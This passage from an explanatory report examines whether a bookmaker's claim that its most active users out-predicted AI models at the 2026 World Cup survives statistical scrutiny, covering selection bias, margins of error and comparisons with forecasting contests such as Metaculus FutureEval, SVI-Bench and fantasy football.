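If 1,000 people each had a 60% chance of picking any match correctly and guessed independently, they would get about 62 of the 104 matches right on average. The best of them could be expected to get about 78 right, or 75%. Among a million such people, the best would get about 82% right.

These people are all equally good, so the leader is just the luckiest and would have an expected hit rate of 60% again in the next tournament. Luck would also inflate the result if a group of top users were reported instead of a single winner. The ten best of the 1,000 would average about 72%, slightly higher than any AI system in the Shanghai Jiao Tong study.

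Choosing a group before the first match avoids this bias. If the company picked ten of the 1,000 in advance, their expected average would be 60%, since they would be as likely to be unlucky as lucky. An average for "most active users" is free of the bias only if their results played no part in selecting them.

Many real fans pick the same favourites, so their guesses aren't independent. Suppose all 1,000 fans made the same pick in 74 matches and guessed independently in the other 30. The best fan could then expect to finish about eight points above the average, compared with 15 if they all guessed independently in every match.

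1xBet Kazakhstan could check whether its best users were skilled by choosing them on their group-stage results and then scoring them only on the knockout matches. Unlike luck from the group stage, skill should carry over to the later matches.

A company that tests a dozen chatbots and reports the best one also gives AI an advantage from selection. This advantage is smaller than the one people get when the best of thousands is chosen, because there are fewer chatbots and they make similar picks.

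### Why millions of users don't remove the luck

Luck can affect the human average in the Lenovo and Migu contest, even with 42 million participants, because they all predicted the same tournament. The margin of error would be less than 0.02 percentage points if every person's picks were independent, but one result can make most of them wrong at once. If 90% picked Spain to beat Cape Verde and Spain didn't win, at most 10% could be right about that match.

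Averaging over many people removes the luck of individual guesses but not the luck of the match results. Suppose results fall in the same proportions as the crowd's picks in the earlier example, where 60% pick the favourite, 25% a draw and 15% the other team. In any match, the share of people who are right is then 60%, 25% or 15%, depending on the result. Over 104 matches, the crowd's average accuracy has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, even with an unlimited number of people.

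The accuracy of the crowd's most common pick is less stable, with a standard error of 4.8 points, because that pick is either right or wrong in each match, like one person's. This applies to the fans in the Shanghai Jiao Tong study, and adding more fans wouldn't reduce the standard error unless they changed the most common pick.

Similarly, twelve AI models made 1,248 picks in the Lenovo and Migu contest, but they often agreed, so those picks provide far less information than 1,248 independent ones would.

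### Which reported leads are larger than chance

Some of the leads in hit rate are too small to pass the paired test, however the individual picks fell:

| Study | Ahead | Behind | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | GPT-5.5, Grok and the bookmaker's odds (71 correct) | Gemini (68) | 3 of 104 |
| Wang, Bian and colleagues | Claude (69) | The bookmaker's favourite (67) | 2 of 104 |
| Shianifar and Faiud | Claude (46) | Six assistants tied for last (42) | 4 of 72 |

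In Ding's study, GPT-5.5 and Grok made the same pick in every match, so their hit rates couldn't have differed.

#### The Shanghai Jiao Tong fans

Wang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for their hit rates and call the comparison with fans and bookmakers only descriptive. Claude with search was one percentage point ahead of the fans, but even over all 104 matches, a hit rate like Claude's would have a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points.

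The fans' four-point lead over the 13 systems combined could also be luck. If the fans and a typical system differed as often as Claude and GPT-5.5 did in AIWC26, the lead would have a standard error of about four points. The fans' wins over 12 of the 13 systems weren't independent, because the systems made many of the same mistakes. A few lucky results for the fans would have put them ahead of most systems at once.

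#### The Lenovo and Migu lead

The AI models' 7.7-point lead over the average person is probably too large to be luck. The organisers haven't published the picks for each match, but a simple example gives an idea of the margin of error. Suppose the favourite won 64.5% of matches, the models always picked it, and 83.5% of people did too, with the rest split evenly between the other two outcomes. These figures almost exactly reproduce the reported averages. The lead would then have a standard error of only 1.2 points, and it would disappear only if favourites won no more than a third of matches.

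The real margin of error must be wider, because people agree more about some matches than others and the matches with the most predictions seem to count for more. Even if it were three times as wide, the 95% range would still exclude zero. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the lead, but the lead could still come from the models' agreement on favourites or the different mixes of matches behind the two averages.

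#### Points and probabilities

Claude's first place in the seven-market study is uncertain. On match predictions alone, it led GPT-5.5 by 22 points, with a 95% interval from 49 points behind to 94 ahead. When Wang, Bian and colleagues resampled the matches 10,000 times, Claude came first in 53.6% of the resamples and GPT-5.5 in 20.6%. Claude's 69-point lead over Gemini was closer to statistical significance, with an interval from 6 points behind to 148 ahead.

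Claude won the first half of the tournament by 14 points, but Doubao Seed won the second half, three points ahead of Claude. All six models had the best score on at least one of the 34 match days.

The Brier scores in LLM-SoccerArena allow a more sensitive test, because small differences in probability count even when two models pick the same outcome. Schröder and colleagues calculated the difference between two models' scores in each match, then randomly reversed the signs 10,000 times to see how large a gap chance would produce. They also made the significance threshold stricter because they were comparing 21 pairs of models.

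After that adjustment, GPT-5.5's lead over Mistral came closest to being significant, at 5.5%. Gemini's lead over Mistral was larger, but GPT-5.5's was presumably more consistent from match to match.

The gain from web search narrowly passed the significance test, with an adjusted probability of 4.5% that chance alone would produce a gain at least this large. The gain was 0.023, smaller than the 0.040 gap between the best and worst models. But the test compared all seven models with and without search on the same matches, so much of the luck cancelled out. The gain from search is one of the few World Cup findings that have passed a published significance test.

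By contrast, the bookmaker's odds beat Claude by only 0.0017 in Ding's study. The margin of error on the search result was about ten times that size, so the odds' first place is almost no evidence of which forecaster was better.

#### Short rounds and betting profits

Human 1.0 placed first in AIWC26's round of 16 by picking seven of eight winners, according to OMGMOG (2026). Someone with a 60% chance of picking each winner would do at least that well about 11% of the time. With seven entrants and several rounds, it isn't surprising that someone had a round like this.

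Betting profits vary even more than hit rates because the odds affect how much each correct pick pays. The 10.0% return from backing every favourite in Ding's study has a margin of error of at least 14 percentage points either way, before any correction for extra time, so it is compatible with a long-run loss. Grok's 10.3% return is no more certain, especially since Grok varied its stakes.

### What 1xBet Kazakhstan would have to publish

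The most useful release for testing the users' lead would be a table with one row per match, showing how many active users picked each outcome, what each AI model picked and what happened. The table wouldn't need to identify any customers. Anyone could then subtract the share of AI models that were right from the share of users who were right in each match, and test whether the mean difference was larger than chance would explain. A percentage for each side wouldn't be enough for this test.

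The company would also have to explain how it made the comparison. Shianifar and Faiud list the records needed to reproduce their own study, including the full prompt, the unedited answers, the tools each model could use and the scoring code. For 1xBet Kazakhstan, the essential information would be:

- **The users:** the definition of "most active", the date the company chose it, and the number of people who qualified, dropped out or skipped matches. Anonymous records for all users, including those it left out, would show whether the selection favoured lucky ones.
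- **The AI models:** their exact versions, the prompts, the search settings and every answer. Several answers to each prompt would show how much a model's picks varied by chance.
- **The timing:** when each user and model made each pick, and whether they could change it later.
- **The scoring:** the rules for extra time, penalties and missing picks, with evidence that the company set them before the tournament.
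- **The odds:** the prices users could see when they made their picks, so that others can compare both sides with always picking the favourite.
- **The other comparisons:** any other user groups, models, rounds or scoring rules the company tried. If it tried 20 and reported the only one that users won, an ordinary significance test would make the result look much stronger than it was.

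## People and AI models in other forecasting contests

A human lead at one World Cup would be weak evidence about forecasting in general, because the tournament involves the same kind of prediction 104 times and bookmakers already make that prediction well. In contests on politics, economics and science, the best AI systems did about as well as the best people by the summer of 2026. People were still clearly better at predicting the next few minutes of a game from video. Chatbots playing fantasy football scored about as well as the average player.

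### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus is a website where people and AI systems estimate the probability of future events. Anyone can enter its Metaculus Cup, which has new topical questions each week and $5,000 in prizes, according to Metaculus (2026). AI systems took the top two places in the summer 2026 edition, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

A system from the London company Mantic won the Cup, according to Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), an article by an AI agent. The headline calls the 676 people the system beat "superforecasters", a term for people with exceptional forecasting records. Most of them probably weren't, because the Cup is also open to beginners.

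Luck may have influenced the final order. On 20 August, Mantic's bot was fifth with 533 points, behind another bot with 661, according to the leaderboard in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

Earlier Cups are more useful for judging 1xBet Kazakhstan's claim, because *AI forecasting in 2026* separates the most active entrants from the rest. It counts people as active if they answered more than 75% of the questions. Metaculus entered its own bots, which are simpler than Mantic's, and the best of them placed as follows:

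| Cup | Place among all entrants | Place among active entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Autumn 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

Each bot beat more than 90% of all entrants but fewer than half of the active ones. Everyone who finished ahead of a bot was active. So a company's most active users could beat an AI model that easily beats the average user.

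Part of this is due to the scoring, though. The Cup adds up points across all questions, so a good forecaster who skips half of them will usually finish behind an equally good one who answers them all. If 1xBet Kazakhstan ranked its users by total points, its most active users would have had the same advantage.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

FutureEval, another Metaculus series, is a stricter test because it selects neither team based on results from the questions used to compare them. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. This is a statistical tie, since chance would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time if the two teams were equally good.

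*FutureEval Spring Results*, Wilson's report on the previous season, explains the method. Between January and April, 173 bots answered 297 questions that counted, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The professionals answered 99 of them, chosen at random. Metaculus picked the ten bots by their results on the other questions, which ran over the same months, so a bot's luck on those didn't carry over into the comparison. It had chosen the professionals for their records in earlier years.

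The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had only the last 90 minutes, but they had the latest news. Neither team could copy the other. For a yes-or-no question, a team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities.

The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

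where ln is the natural logarithm. If the bots gave the actual outcome 60% and the professionals gave it 70%, the score is 100 × ln(0.60 / 0.70) = −15.4. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. These were the averages:

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
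| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The last interval is an estimate from the 93.5% figure. The bots would score −20 if they gave the actual outcome a 50% probability and the professionals gave it 61%, and −0.26 if the professionals gave it 50.1%. Nearly all of the improvement came between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, and the change since then is too small to distinguish from chance.

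The result also depends on which bots count as "AI". In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the same professionals, so the contest could be reported as either a tie or a clear human lead. Individual professionals also did better than the team result suggests. Four of the ten beat every bot, though professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

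#### Bots and chatbots

The strongest bots do more than send a question to a chatbot. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring bot tournament, runs several kinds of news search and research at once, takes screenshots of the pages that will settle the question, and combines several forecasts. Metaculus's own simpler bots search for news, put it into a prompt of about 30 lines and combine five answers. The best of these used GPT-5.1 and came 18th of 173.

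Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that a good system of this kind improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

Most World Cup comparisons tested general-purpose models with a fixed prompt. If 1xBet Kazakhstan did the same, the AI models its users beat were more like Metaculus's simpler bots than the winners of these forecasting tournaments.

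### Predicting the next minutes of play

In *SVI-Bench*, Pan, Yi and colleagues (2026) found a much larger human lead over AI models. They showed the models 3 to 15 minutes of a match and asked multiple-choice questions about what happened next, such as who would score, how the score would change or which tactics a team would use. The full set has 114,000 questions.

The best model without extra training got 43.2% right. A model that the researchers had trained on similar questions got 44.8%, and people with years of experience in the sport got 58.9%. The public's average hit rate after 100 matches in the Lenovo and Migu contest was coincidentally also 58.9%.

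*Sports Journalists Asked Microsoft's Copilot to Predict World Cup Matches* (Wilkins, 2026), an article in the technology magazine Futurism, cites this study as evidence that AI is bad at predicting sport. It describes the test as a football match, but the figures combine football, basketball and ice hockey. The figures are also weak evidence of how well AI predicts who will win a match, because the study's task differs from picking a winner in several ways.

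A match prediction depends mostly on how strong the teams are, which people have written about at length before kick-off. A question about the next minutes depends more on the situation on the pitch, such as who has the ball, how the defence is set up and which player is getting tired. The model has to work this out from the video, without articles or bookmakers' odds to rely on.

The hit rates aren't comparable either, because the 43% is for a mixture of questions that vary in difficulty, while the 65% is for match outcomes. World Cup matches had 2.9 goals on average, so under the Poisson model an average ten-minute period has about a 72% chance of no goal. Someone who always answered "no" when asked whether there would be a goal in the next ten minutes would therefore be right about 72% of the time. Naming the next scorer is much harder.

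Misreading the video explains only a little of the models' trouble. When Pan and colleagues replaced the video with an accurate written account of the play, GPT-5.2's hit rate rose from 38.2% to 41.9%, still far below the human figure. GPT-5.2 was also overconfident, with an average confidence 28 points above its hit rate. People were right about half the time when they were least confident and every time when they were most confident.

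The study is therefore good evidence that experienced viewers could read a game better than the models of early 2026. That skill might help a bettor during a match, but it would have been of little use to 1xBet Kazakhstan's users if they made their picks before kick-off.

Wilkins also reports that USA Today asked Copilot for the scores of the four World Cup matches on 15 June. Copilot predicted a winner in each match, but all four were draws. Anyone who picked the favourite to win each match would also have got all four results wrong.

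### Fantasy football

In fantasy football, people manage imaginary teams of real footballers and score points for what those footballers do in real matches. In Fantasy Premier League, the English league's official game, each manager has a budget of £100 million for 15 footballers, with at most three from one club. Every round, managers choose a line-up and a captain, and usually lose four points for each transfer beyond the free ones.

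Will Thomas had played fantasy football for more than 15 years when his own algorithm beat him for the first time, in the 2025–26 season. The algorithm finished 67,829th of more than 13 million teams, in about the top 0.5%. Antipov (2026) summarises the case from a Reuters report in *15 лет опыта против собственного алгоритма. Ветеран фэнтези-футбола впервые проиграл машине*.

Thomas founded Scoreline.ai, which makes the algorithm and sells predictions to fantasy players, so losing to his own product is good publicity. The final rank is still impressive, although it covers only one season.

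General-purpose chatbots have done worse. The marketing company Scout Digital gives several of them, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the same instructions every week and enters the teams they choose. Over the first eight rounds of 2026–27, the AI teams averaged 499 points, and the average manager scored 502. The top 1,000 managers averaged about 75 points more than the AI teams.

The three-point gap is less than half a point per round. The 75-point gap is much larger, but luck inflates it, because Antipov compares the top 1,000 on the same eight rounds used to rank them.

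A fairer opponent is Simon Gold, a co-founder of Scout Digital, who manages a team without AI. He comfortably beat the chatbots last season but is about level with them this season. The company switches to new versions of the chatbots as they come out, which could explain some of the chatbots' improvement.

The hardest thing for the algorithms to predict is whether a footballer will play at all. An estimate of how many goals a striker will score is useless if the coach leaves him on the bench. Jonas Sand Labakk, who won the game in 2023–24, thinks human judgement helps most here. Knowing who will play seems to matter less for predicting match outcomes, since late news had only a small effect in LLM-SoccerArena.

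### Why the results differ

The contests tested different people on different problems:

| Contest | People | AI side | Number of questions | Public odds or prices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Cup match outcomes | The public, or a group of fans | Mostly general models | 104 | For every match | Depends on which people count |
| FutureEval, summer 2026 | Ten professionals | Ten best bots | A shared sample | For some questions | Statistical tie |
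| SVI-Bench | Experienced followers of the sport | General and specially trained models | 114,000 in the full set | None supplied | People ahead |
| Fantasy football, 2026–27 | Average manager | Chatbots | Eight rounds so far | Player prices, but no probabilities | About level |

The spring FutureEval comparison had 99 questions, slightly fewer than the number of matches in the 2026 World Cup. It could still have detected a gap as large as the one in 2025, because that gap was huge and the score used probabilities instead of picks. Metaculus has also repeated the comparison over several seasons, and a team is unlikely to be lucky in all of them.

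Whether a market price exists probably matters more. When nobody has published a good probability, careful research can give a forecaster an advantage. De Neufville describes an AI agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one Metaculus question, and estimates that an LLM can do a week of his research in half an hour. For a World Cup match, the bookmakers' odds already reflect equivalent research.

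ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters and shows forecasters a market price for some questions. *The copier line* found that 442 of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. KellyBench's models likewise lost money on average when they bet against bookmakers' odds.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were about as accurate as the superforecasters. The institute had last collected the human forecasts in 2024, so it had to estimate how those people would have done on the newer questions.

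Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI anchored to market prices moves whenever the market does, even when the market is overreacting to news. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it too has an interest in the answer.

### Newer models since the World Cup

Stronger models have since replaced those tested in most of the World Cup studies. Ding, for example, used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. By October 2026, First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), a mathematics test, was using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. 1xBet Kazakhstan's August results therefore apply to AI models that are no longer the best available.

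A fair repeat of the comparison with the new models needs matches that haven't been played yet. The World Cup results are now public, so a model could have learned them in training or could look them up.

Newer models may also improve less at football than at other kinds of forecasting. In Ding's study, the best models' probabilities were already about as accurate as the bookmaker's. A stronger model could avoid some of the mistakes that made weaker ones less accurate than always picking the favourite, but to improve much further it would need information that the odds don't already include.
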